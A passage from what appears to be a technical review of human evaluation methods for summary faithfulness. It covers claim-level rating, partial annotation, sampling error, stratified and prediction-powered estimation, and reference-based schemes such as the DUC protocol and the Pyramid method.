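If the second rater reads the next ten articles instead, this rater also finds support for 18 claims, but a different 18. The two raters now agree on 64 claims, and because chance alone would produce agreement on about 70, kappa falls to −0.22. Each rater still gives 28 correct verdicts, but the raters can now see from their disagreement that something is wrong, and by combining their findings they can confirm 36 claims instead of 18.

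A more lenient rule, under which raters accept any claim they haven't seen contradicted, would also hide the problem. If the articles contradict none of the 100 claims, both raters will accept them all, including the ten invented ones. Percent agreement is then 100%, but kappa is undefined because chance agreement is also 100% and the formula divides by zero.

Real raters are less uniform than this, but they often have the same articles in the same order, use the same search box and read the same confident summary. They may also share a time limit. Lv and colleagues told their experts to read both reports in full, compare them side by side in a second reading, and check whether citations supported the claims around them. They suggested 10 to 15 minutes for all this. At 240 words a minute, an expert can read 3,600 words in 15 minutes, so two readings of both reports would fit only if the reports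 averaged 900 words or less, even with no time spent opening citations. If the reports were longer, the experts' agreement is probably evidence about the reports as pieces of writing and very weak evidence about whether the sources support them.

Researchers can make shared gaps easier to notice by giving each rater the articles in a different order and recording which ones they open. This will usually lower agreement, which may be one reason not to expect published studies to do it. Known-answer checks would also help, as long as their evidence comes from all parts of the collection, not just the articles everybody reads first.

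## Judging separate claims, and only some of them

Unlike whole-summary rating, claim-level rating lets researchers use partial annotation, in which raters judge only a sample of a summary's claims to save time.

### From claims to a score

Krishna and colleagues calculated faithfulness with the simplest possible formula:

F = (1 ÷ |C|) × Σ F_c

C is the set of claims in the summary, |C| is the number of claims, and F_c is 1 if the rater finds support for claim c and 0 otherwise. A summary with 34 supported claims out of 40 scores 85%. A system's score is the average of its summaries' scores, so a short summary counts as much as a long one.

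They split sentences into claims at conjunctions and punctuation, because whole sentences contained too much information to judge at once and going down to single names and numbers would have cost too much. For example, "The council closed the bridge in March after inspectors found cracks, and it blamed the contractor" contains three claims, about the closure, the cracks and the blame. Raters saw each clause highlighted within the summary, so they could tell what "it" meant. But splitting can lose the connection between clauses. If the inspectors found the cracks in April, all three claims could be judged correct even though the sentence had the order of events wrong.

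*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), a study of fact-checking for deep research reports, kept sentences whole to avoid errors in splitting them into claims. If the evidence contradicts any part of a sentence, or leaves it unresolved, the whole sentence gets that label. Scoring sentences instead of claims can change the result a lot. Suppose a summary has ten sentences with three claims each, and three of the 30 claims are false. The claim-level score is 90%. The sentence-level score is 70% if the errors are in different sentences and 90% if they are all in one. Faithfulness percentages from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless both split their summaries the same way.

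### Spread between raters

Krishna and colleagues compared the two kinds of rating on 120 summaries, with three raters per summary under each protocol. The table gives the average standard deviation of the three raters' scores, on a 100-point scale.

| Summaries of | Whole-summary rating | Claim-level rating |
|---|---|---|
| Science fiction stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical papers | 11.8 | 7.3 |
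| Biomedical papers, with copying from the source restricted | 11.7 | 9.3 |

Claim-level scores varied less in every row, but the protocols differed in more than the size of the unit. For the stories, the whole-summary ratings came from an earlier study, in which people who had helped create the dataset scored each summary from 1 to 100. New raters judged the claims, answering yes or no. For the biomedical papers, the whole-summary raters used a five-point scale, and two of the three had PhDs in biomedical fields. The claim-level raters were three of the freelancers who had judged the stories. They had passed a test of spotting errors, and they saw passages that a program had highlighted as possibly relevant. Krishna and colleagues used separate groups so that judging claims wouldn't influence anyone's whole-summary scores, but differences between the raters may therefore explain some of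 the difference in variation.

The five-point scale probably explains some of it too. When the scale is stretched to 100 points, neighbouring scores are 20 or 25 points apart. If two raters choose 4 and the third chooses 5, the standard deviation is between 9 and 14 points, depending on how one calculates it. One rater differing by a single step would therefore produce about the whole-summary spread of 11.8. In a summary with 20 claims, a different verdict on one claim moves a rater's score by only five points. The scale can't explain the result for stories, where raters could choose any number from 1 to 100 and the gap was much larger.

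The spread can also be small when raters find different errors. Two raters could each reject two of 20 claims, with no overlap, and both arrive at 90%. On the biomedical papers, all three raters gave the same verdict on 74% of claims, compared with 82% on the stories.

The spread could even shrink just because claim-level scores fell within a narrower range, but another result suggests that this isn't the full explanation. Krishna and colleagues measured how well automatic metrics correlated with the human scores, and a correlation doesn't depend on how wide a range the scores cover. For biomedical papers, the average uncertainty in these correlations was 0.15 with claim-level ratings and 0.35 with whole-summary ratings. Both kinds of rating put the systems in the same order. Claim-level rating therefore seems more precise, but it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from the smaller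 units.

### Judging half the claims

To test partial annotation, Krishna and colleagues reused the verdicts they already had. They drew random subsets of each summary's claims, from 10% to 90%, and checked how the scores would have changed. With half the claims, the ranking of summaries had a Kendall correlation of 0.78 to 0.89 with the ranking from all the claims. This statistic looks at every pair of summaries:

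τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.78 means that 11% of the pairs changed order, and 0.89 means that about 5% did.

When raters judged only half the claims, the spread between raters was 30% to 40% larger than when they judged all of them. That would raise it from 6.8 to about 9 points for stories and from 7.3 to about 10 for biomedical papers, which is still less than the spread for whole-summary ratings. But when raters judged 30% of the claims or fewer, their ratings for biomedical papers varied more than whole-summary ratings did.

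Giving each rater a different random half of the claims worked better than giving all three the same half. This makes sense because three separate halves together cover 87.5% of the claims on average, whereas a shared half covers only 50%. The disadvantage is that the three raters have only about one claim in eight in common, so there is less data for measuring agreement.

These correlations are probably a little too high. The partial scores came from the same verdicts as the full scores, so a rater's mistakes appeared in both. The raters had also judged every claim, so they would have known the documents better than someone who had judged only half.

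Judging fewer claims also saves relatively little time when raters have to read all the sources first. In the example of 50 articles, if a summary has 40 claims and each takes five minutes to judge after the reading, the whole job takes 617 minutes. Judging half the claims saves 100 minutes, or 16%. Sampling saves much more when raters have to research each claim separately. Huang and colleagues sampled 40 claims per report in *DeepFact* because they found that a report could contain hundreds of claims and that one difficult claim could take hours.

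### Sampling error

Suppose that 85% of a summary's 40 claims have support, and a rater judges a random 20. The standard error, which measures how far the sample's score typically falls from the true one, is:

standard error = √[p(1 − p) ÷ n × (N − n) ÷ (N − 1)]

= √[0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 20 × 20 ÷ 39] = 0.057

Here p is the true share of supported claims, N is the number of claims in the summary, and n is the number judged. The last factor corrects for sampling a large part of a small set, and is zero when the rater judges every claim.

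A standard error of 5.7 points gives a 95% range of roughly 74% to 96%, which is too wide to tell whether this summary is better than one that is 80% faithful. But these errors tend to cancel out over many summaries. With 30 similar summaries from one system, the standard error of the system's average would be about 5.7 ÷ √30, or one point, though the choice of topics and raters would add more uncertainty. Partial annotation is therefore much better suited to comparing systems than to checking a particular summary that somebody intends to use.

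### When only a few claims are false

If two of the 40 claims are false, a random sample of 20 will miss both about 24% of the time. The first false claim has a 20/40 chance of being left out of the sample. If it is, the second has a 19/39 chance of being left out too, and multiplying the two chances gives about 0.24.

| False claims among 40 | Chance of missing all of them: 10 judged | 20 judged | 30 judged |
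|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 56% | 24% | 6% |
| 4 | 30% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 6 | 15% | 1% | Under 0.1% |

When the sample misses both false claims, the summary scores 100% instead of 95%. That is an ordinary error in an estimate of average quality. But the rater has also wrongly reported that the summary contains no mistakes, and whether it contains any may be all a reader wanted to know. Even if four of the 40 claims were false, a random sample of 20 would miss all of them about 5% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of two false claims, a rater has to judge 31 of the 40, which saves little work.

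Krishna and colleagues recognized this limitation but considered it unimportant for the systems of the time, which made many errors. They tested BART, BigBird and LongT5, all released before ChatGPT. In the example with six false claims, or 85% faithfulness, raters who judge half the claims will almost always find at least one of the false ones. If newer systems make only one or two errors per summary, raters who judge half the claims will often find none.

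Comparing systems also becomes harder as errors become rarer. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a system that gets 15% of claims wrong from one that gets 7.5% wrong, at the usual 5% significance level, raters need to judge about 275 claims from each system. For error rates of 5% and 2.5%, they need to judge about 900 from each. Both figures assume that errors are independent, but one misunderstanding can produce several false claims in the same summary, so the real numbers are probably higher.

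All of this assumes that raters recognize every false claim they judge. In *DeepFact*, Huang and colleagues had PhD-level specialists judge a set of claims that included some already known to be true or false, and the specialists got only 60.8% of these known claims right. Four-fifths of the known claims were false, so the specialists must have caught between half and three-quarters of the false ones. If a rater catches 60% of false claims, the chance of reporting no errors in the example with two false claims rises from 24% to 49%. Even if the rater judged all 40 claims, the chance of missing both false ones would be 16%.

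### Sampling by importance and risk

When false claims are rare, raters can spend more of their time where errors are most likely or would matter most. This is a form of stratified sampling, in which researchers divide the claims into groups, called strata, and sample each group separately. Huang and colleagues chose claims for *DeepFact* in four steps:

1. Give each claim an importance level from 1 to 5. At level 5, the report's main argument would fail without the claim. At level 1, the claim is irrelevant or redundant.
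2. Set a quota for each level. Their example gives 40% of the places to level 5, 35% to level 4, 20% to level 3, 5% to level 2 and none to level 1. If a level has too few claims, the other levels share its unused places.
3. Have an automatic fact-checker mark each claim as supported or doubtful.
4. Draw claims at random within each level, giving doubtful ones a higher weight. On each draw, a claim's chance of selection is its weight divided by the total weight of the claims in its level.

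For a sample of 40, the quotas are 16, 14, 8, 2 and 0. Suppose a level contains 40 claims and the fact-checker doubts ten of them. If doubtful claims have a weight of 3 and the others a weight of 1, each group has a total weight of 30, so the doubtful claims will get half of the first draws despite being only a quarter of the level.

A simple average of such a sample would make the report look worse than it is, since the sample contains too many suspect claims. Researchers can correct for this by weighting each stratum's result by its true size:

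estimate = Σ (N_h ÷ N) × ȳ_h

N_h is the number of claims in stratum h, N is the total number of claims, and ȳ_h is the share of judged claims in stratum h that have support. Suppose a fact-checker doubts 40 of a report's 200 claims and approves the other 160. Raters judge 20 claims from each group and find support for 12 of the doubted claims (60%) and 19 of the approved ones (95%). The simple average is 77.5%, but the weighted estimate is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 95% = 88%.

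If those rates hold for the full groups, the estimate has a standard error of 4.0 points, modestly better than the 4.6 for a simple random sample of 40. The bigger advantage is that raters find nine errors in the stratified sample, while they would find about five in a simple random sample.

Raters still need to check some of the approved claims. In this example, eight of the report's 24 false claims are among them, and a team that sent raters only the doubtful claims would miss all eight. Setting a quota of zero for unimportant claims causes the same problem, because weighting can't recover information about a group that nobody sampled. This mattered less to Huang and colleagues, who wanted a challenging set of claims for testing fact-checkers and weren't scoring whole reports.

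### Correcting automatic scores with human verdicts

An automatic checker can also contribute to the estimate itself. Suppose a checker judges 10,000 claims from many summaries, and raters judge a random 200 of them. Within those 200, the checker approves 93% and the raters approve 86%, so the checker's approval rate is seven percentage points too high. If it approves 92% of the other 9,800 claims, a reasonable estimate of the raters' approval rate for those claims is 92 − 7 = 85%.

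In general, the estimator is:

estimate = λ × (average automatic score of the unjudged claims) + average over the judged claims of (human verdict − λ × automatic score)

λ sets the checker's weight in the estimate. The example above uses λ = 1, and λ = 0 ignores the checker. For any fixed λ, the estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over repeated samples, even if the checker is badly biased. This is because the formula adds the checker's average in one place and subtracts it in another, so any constant tendency to score too high cancels out.

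*The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) proposed an estimator of this kind for judging generated text. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) developed the idea into a general method for calculating confidence intervals, and its follow-up, *PPI++* (Angelopoulos and two colleagues, 2023), showed how to choose λ from the data.

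How much human work this saves depends on the checker and the raters. The formula that Chaganty and colleagues derived simplifies to:

share of human judgments saved = ρ² ÷ (1 + γ)

The correlation ρ measures how closely the automatic scores follow the average human judgment of each item. The ratio γ is the variance caused by inconsistent raters divided by the real variance in quality between items. With perfectly consistent raters, a correlation of about 0.71 would halve the number of human ratings needed. But when Chaganty and colleagues had people rate the overall quality of news summaries, γ was 1, so even a perfect automatic score could have saved only half the ratings, and a correlation of 0.5 would have saved 12.5%.

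In practice, they saved 7% to 13% on summarization and question answering. Their metrics compared the wording or meaning of a text with a reference, and their summary raters judged language quality, not faithfulness. Today's AI checkers may well correlate better with human verdicts, but that wouldn't make the raters more consistent.

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, tested the approach on machine translation by estimating the difference in quality between two systems. When they relied on an AI judge alone, their 95% confidence intervals were narrow but contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Combining the AI's scores with human ones raised that share to nearly 95% and gave narrower intervals than human scores alone would. In simulations with few human scores, however, the standard significance test produced too many false positives.

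The method has several assumptions that are easy to break when raters can't read everything. Researchers must choose the judged items at random, and the checker must score many more items than the raters do. Researchers also shouldn't reuse the checker's training data. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) found with housing data that doing so makes the confidence intervals too narrow. It also found that if labels are missing for reasons related to the answer, every method gives biased results, including using the human labels alone. This would happen if raters skipped the claims hardest to verify, since false claims are likely to be among them. The correction also moves the estimate towards what raters would say. If raters reject true claims because the evidence is in articles they haven't opened, the corrected estimate will include the same mistake.

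Researchers can also correct a checker's approval rate for the two kinds of error it makes. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a small set of human labels to estimate how often an AI judge approves good items and how often it approves bad ones. Suppose a checker approves 90% of supported claims, 30% of unsupported ones, and 84% of all claims. The true share of supported claims is then (0.84 − 0.30) ÷ (0.90 − 0.30) = 90%. The approval rate for unsupported claims is difficult to estimate when the summaries are good. If 5% of claims are unsupported, a random sample of 100 will contain only about five of them.

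### Stratify first

One correction may not suit every claim, because a checker can be better at some judgments than others. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, give the example of an answer that is easy to confirm when Wikipedia contains it but hard to reject when a search finds nothing either way. They divide the items into strata, choose a separate λ for each, and combine the results using the strata's true sizes.

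But stratification may provide most of the benefit without correction. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested this on three datasets of human preferences between AI responses and on the output of 19 question-answering systems, where raters had judged whether the cited evidence supported each answer, a task close to judging faithfulness. As a baseline, they sorted items into ten bins by automatic score, sampled each bin in proportion to its size, and averaged only the human judgments, weighted by bin. Adding the best correction of the type they tested reduced the average squared error by only 1.00% to 5.27% when raters judged a quarter of the items.

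Correction helps when a sample happens to contain too many high-scoring items. Sampling each score bin in proportion to its size already prevents most of that imbalance, so there is less left to correct.

Liu and colleagues also tested giving some bins more than their share of human judgments. This sometimes helped considerably, but it increased the error when the checker was confident about items on which human judgments varied. Another approach used a first round of human judgments to plan the second. On the question-answering data, a moderate version improved the estimates for 17 of the 19 systems, compared with allocating judgments to bins by the automatic scores alone. However, the ordinary 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. For most teams, proportional sampling from ten bins looks like a sensible default, since it needs no pilot study and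 gives an unbiased estimate.

### Choosing which summaries to judge

Researchers can also choose which source texts to include in the evaluation. In *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?*, Zouhar, Cui and Sachan (2025) looked for subsets that would rank systems in the same order as the full set. They compared several rules, such as choosing texts on which the systems' automatic scores differ most or their outputs vary most.

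For summarization, they used existing human ratings of 17 systems on 100 texts. The best rule was to choose texts on which the systems' automatic ranking resembled their automatic ranking over all 100. It matched the accuracy of random selection with about 71% as many texts. Choosing texts with varied outputs required 89% as many, and a method borrowed from educational testing required almost as many as random selection.

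Unlike sampling claims, leaving out whole texts also saves reading time. In the example of 30 topics with 50 articles each, dropping 29% of the topics would save about 180 of the 625 hours of reading. It is uncertain whether the result would carry over to such large collections, because the summarization test used short news articles.

In translation, Zouhar and colleagues found that the texts systems handled worst also tended to take longer to judge, so selecting the hardest texts can increase the time raters need. If researchers pick texts that one system handled poorly, the comparison will also be unfair to that system. And because the selected texts aren't a random sample, a system's average score on them doesn't estimate its average on the full set. The method can therefore help researchers decide which summarizer is best, but it can't measure how faithful that summarizer is.

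### A wrong date and a reversed conclusion

The basic formula counts every claim equally, a problem that none of these sampling methods solves. Suppose two summaries of the same drug trial each make 40 claims, one of which is wrong. Both summaries score 97.5%, even if one gives the year of the trial as 2018 instead of 2019 and the other says the drug increased deaths when it reduced them.

Weighting all claims equally also rewards padding. A summary with two false claims out of 20 scores 90%, and adding 20 true but trivial claims raises the score to 95%, although both errors remain.

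Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that some claims matter more than others. They suggest that in medical summaries, for example, claims about the patients, treatments and outcomes could count for more. But they point out that importance is hard to define consistently across subjects and depends on the reader. A historian of medicine, for example, might care about the year.

One option is to use the importance levels from *DeepFact* as weights, although Huang and colleagues used them only for sampling:

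weighted score = Σ (w_c × F_c) ÷ Σ w_c

Suppose two of the 40 claims are at level 5, eight at level 4, twenty at level 3 and ten at level 2. The weights add up to 122, so a false claim at level 5 lowers the score by 5 ÷ 122, or 4.1 points, and one at level 2 lowers it by 1.6. The reversed conclusion now lowers the score more than the wrong date does, but a summary with only that error still scores 96%. If each level had twice the weight of the level below it, the penalty would rise to about 8 points, but any choice of weights is somewhat arbitrary. It may be more useful to report the number of false claims at each level beside the average, so that the average can't hide a serious error.

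The *DeepFact* levels describe how much a report's argument depends on a claim, but not how serious an error in that claim is. "The 2018 trial found that the drug reduced deaths" may be the most important sentence in the summary, but if only the year is wrong, the conclusion still holds. To capture severity, raters would have to judge how misleading each error is as well as whether the claim has support, and they could disagree about that too. An alternative is to weight each piece of information by how many people included it in their own summaries of the same sources, which requires several reference summaries.

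## Comparing with summaries written by people who read the sources

If someone reads the whole source collection and writes a reference summary, raters can compare other summaries with it instead of with the sources. For a collection of 50 long articles, raters then read for a minute or two instead of about seven hours. References mainly help with coverage, because raters can check which of the reference's points a summary leaves out. They help much less with faithfulness. A good summary can also score badly just because it contains different points from the reference.

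### The protocol of the Document Understanding Conferences

NIST used reference summaries in its DUC evaluations from the start. Over and Liggett describe the procedure in 2002:

1. NIST analysts chose sets of about ten news articles on one subject, such as Hurricane Gilbert or Margaret Thatcher.
2. Assessors read the articles on paper and wrote a 200-word summary of each set, which they then cut down to make shorter versions.
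3. Software divided each reference summary into units, most of them about as long as a clause.
4. For each unit, an assessor marked every sentence of a system's summary that expressed at least some of the same facts. The assessor then estimated how much of the unit's meaning those sentences expressed together, from 0% to 100% in steps of 20.
5. The average over all units was the summary's coverage score.

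If a reference had four units and the assessor chose 100%, 40%, 0% and 0%, the summary scored 35%. In the main evaluation, the assessors used references they had written themselves, so they also knew the articles and knew much more than raters who have only the reference.

Software divided the references into units, and assessors complained that some were too small to express anything. The last unit in one of NIST's examples is "to carry". A bigger problem was that assessors found no match for most units. They chose 0% for 62% of them, and for about 42% even when the summary they were judging was by another person. Over and Liggett attribute this to real differences in content.

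In *The Effects of Human Variation in DUC Summarization Evaluation*, Harman and Over quote two reference summaries of the same set of articles about US military aircraft crashes. One describes in general terms how often such crashes happen and when they attract press coverage. The other lists crashes by year and type of aircraft. A short summary could hardly match both.

Harman and Over also measured how much the choice of reference affected scores. For 20 document sets from 2001, one person judged the same summaries against two references written by other people. On average, the two scores differed by 48% of the higher score for 50-word summaries and by 42.5% for 200-word summaries.

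### The Pyramid method

Nenkova and Passonneau introduced the Pyramid method in 2004 to take account of these differences. They assumed that if several people independently include a point in their summaries, it is probably more important than a point that only one of them includes. The method therefore needs several references for each source collection. Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown (2007), in *The Pyramid Method*, explain it in detail:

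1. Compare the references and mark their content units, which are pieces of information that appear in one or more of them. A unit can be as short as one word but no longer than a clause.
2. Give each unit a weight equal to the number of references that contain it.
3. Find which of these units appear in the summary under evaluation, and add up their weights.
4. Divide by the highest total that any summary with the same number of units could have.

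In their example, six people summarized articles about Jose Ignacio Lopez, a General Motors executive whose move to Volkswagen led to an industrial espionage case. All six mentioned that he changed companies, so that unit has a weight of 6. Three gave the date as March 1993, so the date has a weight of 3. The wording varied from "he left GM for VW" to "the hiring of Jose Ignacio Lopez", so the method relies on people to recognize matching units.

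The name comes from the shape that usually results when the units are stacked by weight, with a few that everyone included at the top and many that only one person included at the bottom. Suppose four references produce these units:

| References that contain the unit | Number of units |
|---|---|
| 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 6 |

A summary contains three units, with weights 4, 3 and 1, which sum to 8. The best possible summary with three units would contain both units of weight 4 and one of weight 3, for a total of 11. The score is 8 ÷ 11 = 0.73.

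Nenkova and colleagues also define a modified score, which divides by the best total possible with the average number of units in a reference. In this example the references average (2 × 4 + 2 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 6 × 1) ÷ 4 = 6 units, and the best total for six units is 4 + 4 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 18. The modified score is therefore 8 ÷ 18 = 0.44. It is lower than the original score because it also reflects that the summary contains only half as much information as a typical reference. The original score only measures whether the summary's units were well chosen.

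DUC tried the method in 2005 on 20 document sets. For six of them, two people independently matched the same 27 summaries with the content units, which numbered 88 to 171 per set. Krippendorff's alpha for the matches ranged from 0.49 to 0.68, which isn't especially high. The two people's modified scores agreed better, with correlations from 0.78 to 0.95. Different matches can lead to similar totals, since two units of weight 2 count as much as one of weight 4.

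In one document set, however, the two people's modified scores differed by 0.10 on average, the largest difference among the six sets, even though their alpha of 0.67 was the second highest. One of them had been short of time and hadn't used the script for checking consistency.

NIST also had two assessors rate how well each summary as a whole responded to the topic. Across the 25 automatic systems, the modified Pyramid score correlated at 0.81 and 0.90 with the two assessors' ratings, which correlated at 0.83 with each other. The score therefore agreed with each assessor about as well as the assessors agreed with each other. However, a version of ROUGE that counts shared two-word sequences also correlated at 0.90 with the modified score. Nenkova and colleagues don't consider that high enough for ROUGE to replace people, but for a rough ranking of the 2005 systems, careful matching by hand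 had only a limited advantage. Its clearer advantage is that it identifies which important points a summary left out.

### How many references are enough

Nenkova and colleagues collected ten summaries for each of three document sets to find out how scores depend on the number of references. They scored pairs of summaries against different subsets of the others, treating the scores from nine references as correct and ignoring differences smaller than 0.06. With only one reference, the same summary could score anywhere from about 0.3 to nearly 0.8, depending on who wrote the reference.

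| References | Chance of reversing a real difference | Chance of any error | Average rank correlation with nine references |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 35% | 0.41 |
| 2 | 3% | 26% | 0.65 |
| 3 | 1% | 18% | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0% | 14% | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0% | 10% | 1.00 |

The errors in the third column include missing a real difference and finding one between summaries that are about equally good. Nenkova and colleagues conclude that four or five references are a good compromise between effort and stability. The evidence is thin, because it comes from three sets of about ten articles, and the last column comes from ranking only five summaries at a time. Some of the improvement is also automatic, because the smaller groups of references came from the same pool of nine, and a larger group overlaps more with the standard of comparison.

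Teufel and van Halteren had estimated that stable results need 20 to 30 references. Nenkova and colleagues attribute this higher estimate to a stricter test, which required an average rank correlation of 0.95 and counted even tiny score differences in the ranking. If six systems score between 0.64 and 0.69 with one group of references and in exactly the opposite order with another, the rank correlation is −1, but under the 0.06 rule all six count as equal both times. The smaller number of references therefore seems reasonable for anyone who doesn't care about such small differences. But van Halteren and Teufel found that new content kept appearing as they added summaries of the same text, up to the 50 they had collected, so even 30 references won't include every point a sensible person might choose.

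Comparing systems over many topics requires fewer references per topic, because a reference that favors one system on one topic may favor another system on the next. Harman and Over found that the 12 systems' scores from two sets of references had a correlation of 0.64 over 20 document sets, which is low enough that systems with similar scores could easily change places. In 2003, when both the reference and the assessor changed, the correlations were between 0.79 and 0.90 over 30 sets. Harman and Over describe the rankings as stable on average and warn against relying on scores for a single document set.

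Researchers who have time for only forty readings could produce one reference summary for each of 40 topics, or four for each of ten. One per topic is probably better for ranking systems, as long as nobody relies on the individual scores. Four reference summaries of the same sources are much more useful for deciding whether one particular summary of those sources is good.

Researchers can reuse references in later studies. In the earlier example of 30 collections of 50 articles, writing four references for each collection would take about 833 hours of reading, compared with 625 hours for three raters working without references. A second study with new raters would need another 625 hours of source reading without references, but none with them. Total reading over the two studies would therefore be lower with references, although these figures exclude the time spent writing references and marking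 content units.

None of these studies used collections as large as 100,000 words. A 250-word summary of that much text has to omit far more than a 250-word summary of ten news articles. Writers would probably differ more in what they included, so four reference summaries may not be enough.

### Sampled units and atomic facts

The original Pyramid method needs trained people to find every content unit and merge the ones that match. Shapira, Gabay and colleagues (2019), in *Crowdsourcing Lightweight Pyramids for Manual Summary Evaluation*, replaced them with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Two workers read each reference summary, and each extracted eight short statements of important facts. After removing duplicates within each reference, the researchers sampled 32 of the roughly 51 statements that remained per topic from four references. Five workers then judged whether each statement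 could be inferred from a system's summary, and the majority decided. The score was the percentage of statements found.

Shapira and colleagues didn't merge matching statements or weight them. But a fact mentioned in all four references can enter the pool four times, so it is more likely to be sampled and may count more than once. This imitates the weighting without anyone having to decide which statements mean the same thing. For some difficult topics, the sample of 32 statements seemed to miss important information and lower the scores unfairly.

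Collecting the statements cost $4.80 per topic. Judging one system's summaries of 20 topics cost $108. The researchers compared the resulting system scores with the original Pyramid scores on data from DUC 2005 and 2006, and did the same for NIST experts' whole-summary ratings:

| Data | Correlation of crowd scores with Pyramid scores | Correlation of expert ratings with Pyramid scores |
|---|---|---|
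| DUC 2005 (10 topics) | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| DUC 2006 (20 topics) | 0.74 | 0.60 |

The crowd workers did at least as well as the experts by this measure, though the comparison favours them because their scores and the Pyramid scores came from the same references. When Shapira and colleagues repeated the judging for eight systems, scores changed by 10% on average, compared with 24% for crowd workers' whole-summary ratings in an earlier study with a similar setup. The method could not be made much cheaper, because using three workers per statement instead of five lowered the correlations by 6 to 8 points.

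Many datasets, including the widely used news collection CNN/DailyMail, have only one reference per text, so units cannot be weighted by how many references contain them. Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization*, extracted about 10.5 units per CNN/DailyMail reference and paid crowd workers $0.15 to $0.20 per summary to look for them.

Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, also used one reference per text, and made the units smaller so that they would be easier to judge yes or no. Each of their atomic content units contains a single fact and only the context needed to understand it. The researchers wrote all the units, and crowd workers who had passed a test looked for them in the summaries. Agreement between workers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.75, compared with 0.22 to 0.35 when workers from the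 same pool rated whole summaries from 1 to 5.

Part of this agreement comes from giving all the raters the same list of units. Writing the list is more subjective, and Liu and colleagues admit that "it can be impossible to provide a practical definition" of an atomic fact. They argue that this doesn't make comparisons unfair, since every system is scored against the same list. But according to *QAPyramid* (2024), it makes the scores harder to reproduce, because different people divide the same text into different units.

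Language models can also write the units. In *On the Role of Summary Content Units in Text Summarization Evaluation* (2024), raters judged a language model's units to be about as good as those written by people. But the human-written units worked substantially better for scoring individual summaries of shorter texts, so the raters apparently missed some quality that matters for scoring.

Counting matched units also rewards length, since a longer summary has room for more of them. DUC limited this problem by setting a maximum length. Liu and colleagues instead multiplied the score by a penalty when a summary was longer than the reference:

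adjusted score = (units found ÷ all units) × e^((1 − L) ÷ α)

L is the summary's length divided by the reference's length, and α controls the strength of the penalty (it is unrelated to Krippendorff's alpha). The researchers chose α to remove the correlation between score and length. On CNN/DailyMail, the system CTRLSum scored highest before the adjustment, and BRIO scored highest afterwards. The choice of α is sensible, but readers who want more detail might reasonably prefer the original ranking.

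### Correct points that the references lack

Reference-based scoring treats the reference writers' choices as correct, so a true and important point earns no credit if no reference includes it. Nenkova and colleagues cite Marcu's report that some systems at DUC 2001 lost credit this way for content that assessors had considered highly relevant.

Liu and colleagues may have found a larger example. Crowd workers looked for atomic content units and also rated how well summaries covered the important information in the article itself. The researchers used versions of BART and BRIO trained on this dataset's references, but did not fine-tune the general-purpose models GPT-3 and T0 for it.

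| Summaries by | Rating against the article (1 to 5) | Share of reference units found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.76 | 27% |
| BART | 3.52 | 37% |
| BRIO | 3.49 | 43% |
| T0 | 3.24 | 30% |
| The reference's author | 2.94 | – |

GPT-3 ranked first on one measure and last on the other. Workers rated the reference summaries below those from every system. Across 12 systems, including BART and BRIO but not GPT-3 or T0, ratings against the article had a correlation of −0.09 with the length-adjusted unit score.

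Liu and colleagues blame the ratings. They also asked workers which summaries they liked without showing them the article, and these preferences correlated at 0.93 with the ratings of how well the summaries covered it. Longer summaries scored much higher on both. This is good evidence that the workers were mostly rating general appeal, but it doesn't show that the references contained the right content. GPT-3 may have left out important facts, or it may have included different facts that were just as important. To find out which, somebody would have to read the articles and judge how important the points found only in GPT-3's summaries are.

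### Invented statements

References are even less suited to catching invented statements. Suppose the summary in the Pyramid example gains a fourth unit of information that isn't in any reference. The highest possible total for four units is 4 + 4 + 3 + 3 = 14.

| Summary | Original score | Modified score |
|---|---|---|
| Three units with weights 4, 3 and 1 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| The same, plus a true point | 0.57 | 0.44 |
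| The same, plus an invented statement | 0.57 | 0.44 |

Both additions lower the original score equally, and neither affects the modified score. Nenkova and colleagues found that the modified score worked better in 2005. It was less sensitive to raters' mistakes and took less work, partly because raters no longer had to count the units in unmatched text, which many of them had been unsure how to do. But nobody had to look closely at the text most likely to contain invented claims, either.

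At DUC in 2002, assessors judged sentences that matched nothing in the reference only on their relevance to its subject, so they would have accepted an invented death toll in a summary about a hurricane. A match doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since Shapira and colleagues told workers to ignore minor differences in content.

The references can be wrong too. Harman and Over quote two references that give different amounts for the Exxon Valdez oil spill, 8.4 million and 11.3 million gallons. A rater who had only one of them could not tell that the figure was in doubt.

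References could still reduce the work of checking faithfulness. If a claim appears in several references, their writers probably found it in the sources, so raters could accept it provisionally and search the sources only for claims that appear in none.

### One expert and 62 examples

Pratapa and Mitamura (2025), in *Scaling Multi-Document Event Summarization*, used references to compare four ways of summarizing about 100 documents at once with the same AI model, Llama-3.1-8B:

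- Full context: the model receives all the documents together.
- Hierarchical: it summarizes each document and then merges the summaries in stages.
- Incremental: it reads the documents in order and keeps updating one summary.
- Retrieval: a search program selects the most relevant documents, and the model summarizes those.

One expert, the paper's first author, judged 62 randomly chosen examples from the SummHay dataset. For each, the expert compared four summaries with the reference and picked the best and the worst, with ties allowed. The summaries were unlabelled and in random order.

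| Method | Times best | Times worst |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 45 | 4 |
| Full context | 28 | 10 |
| Incremental | 18 | 21 |
| Hierarchical | 13 | 44 |

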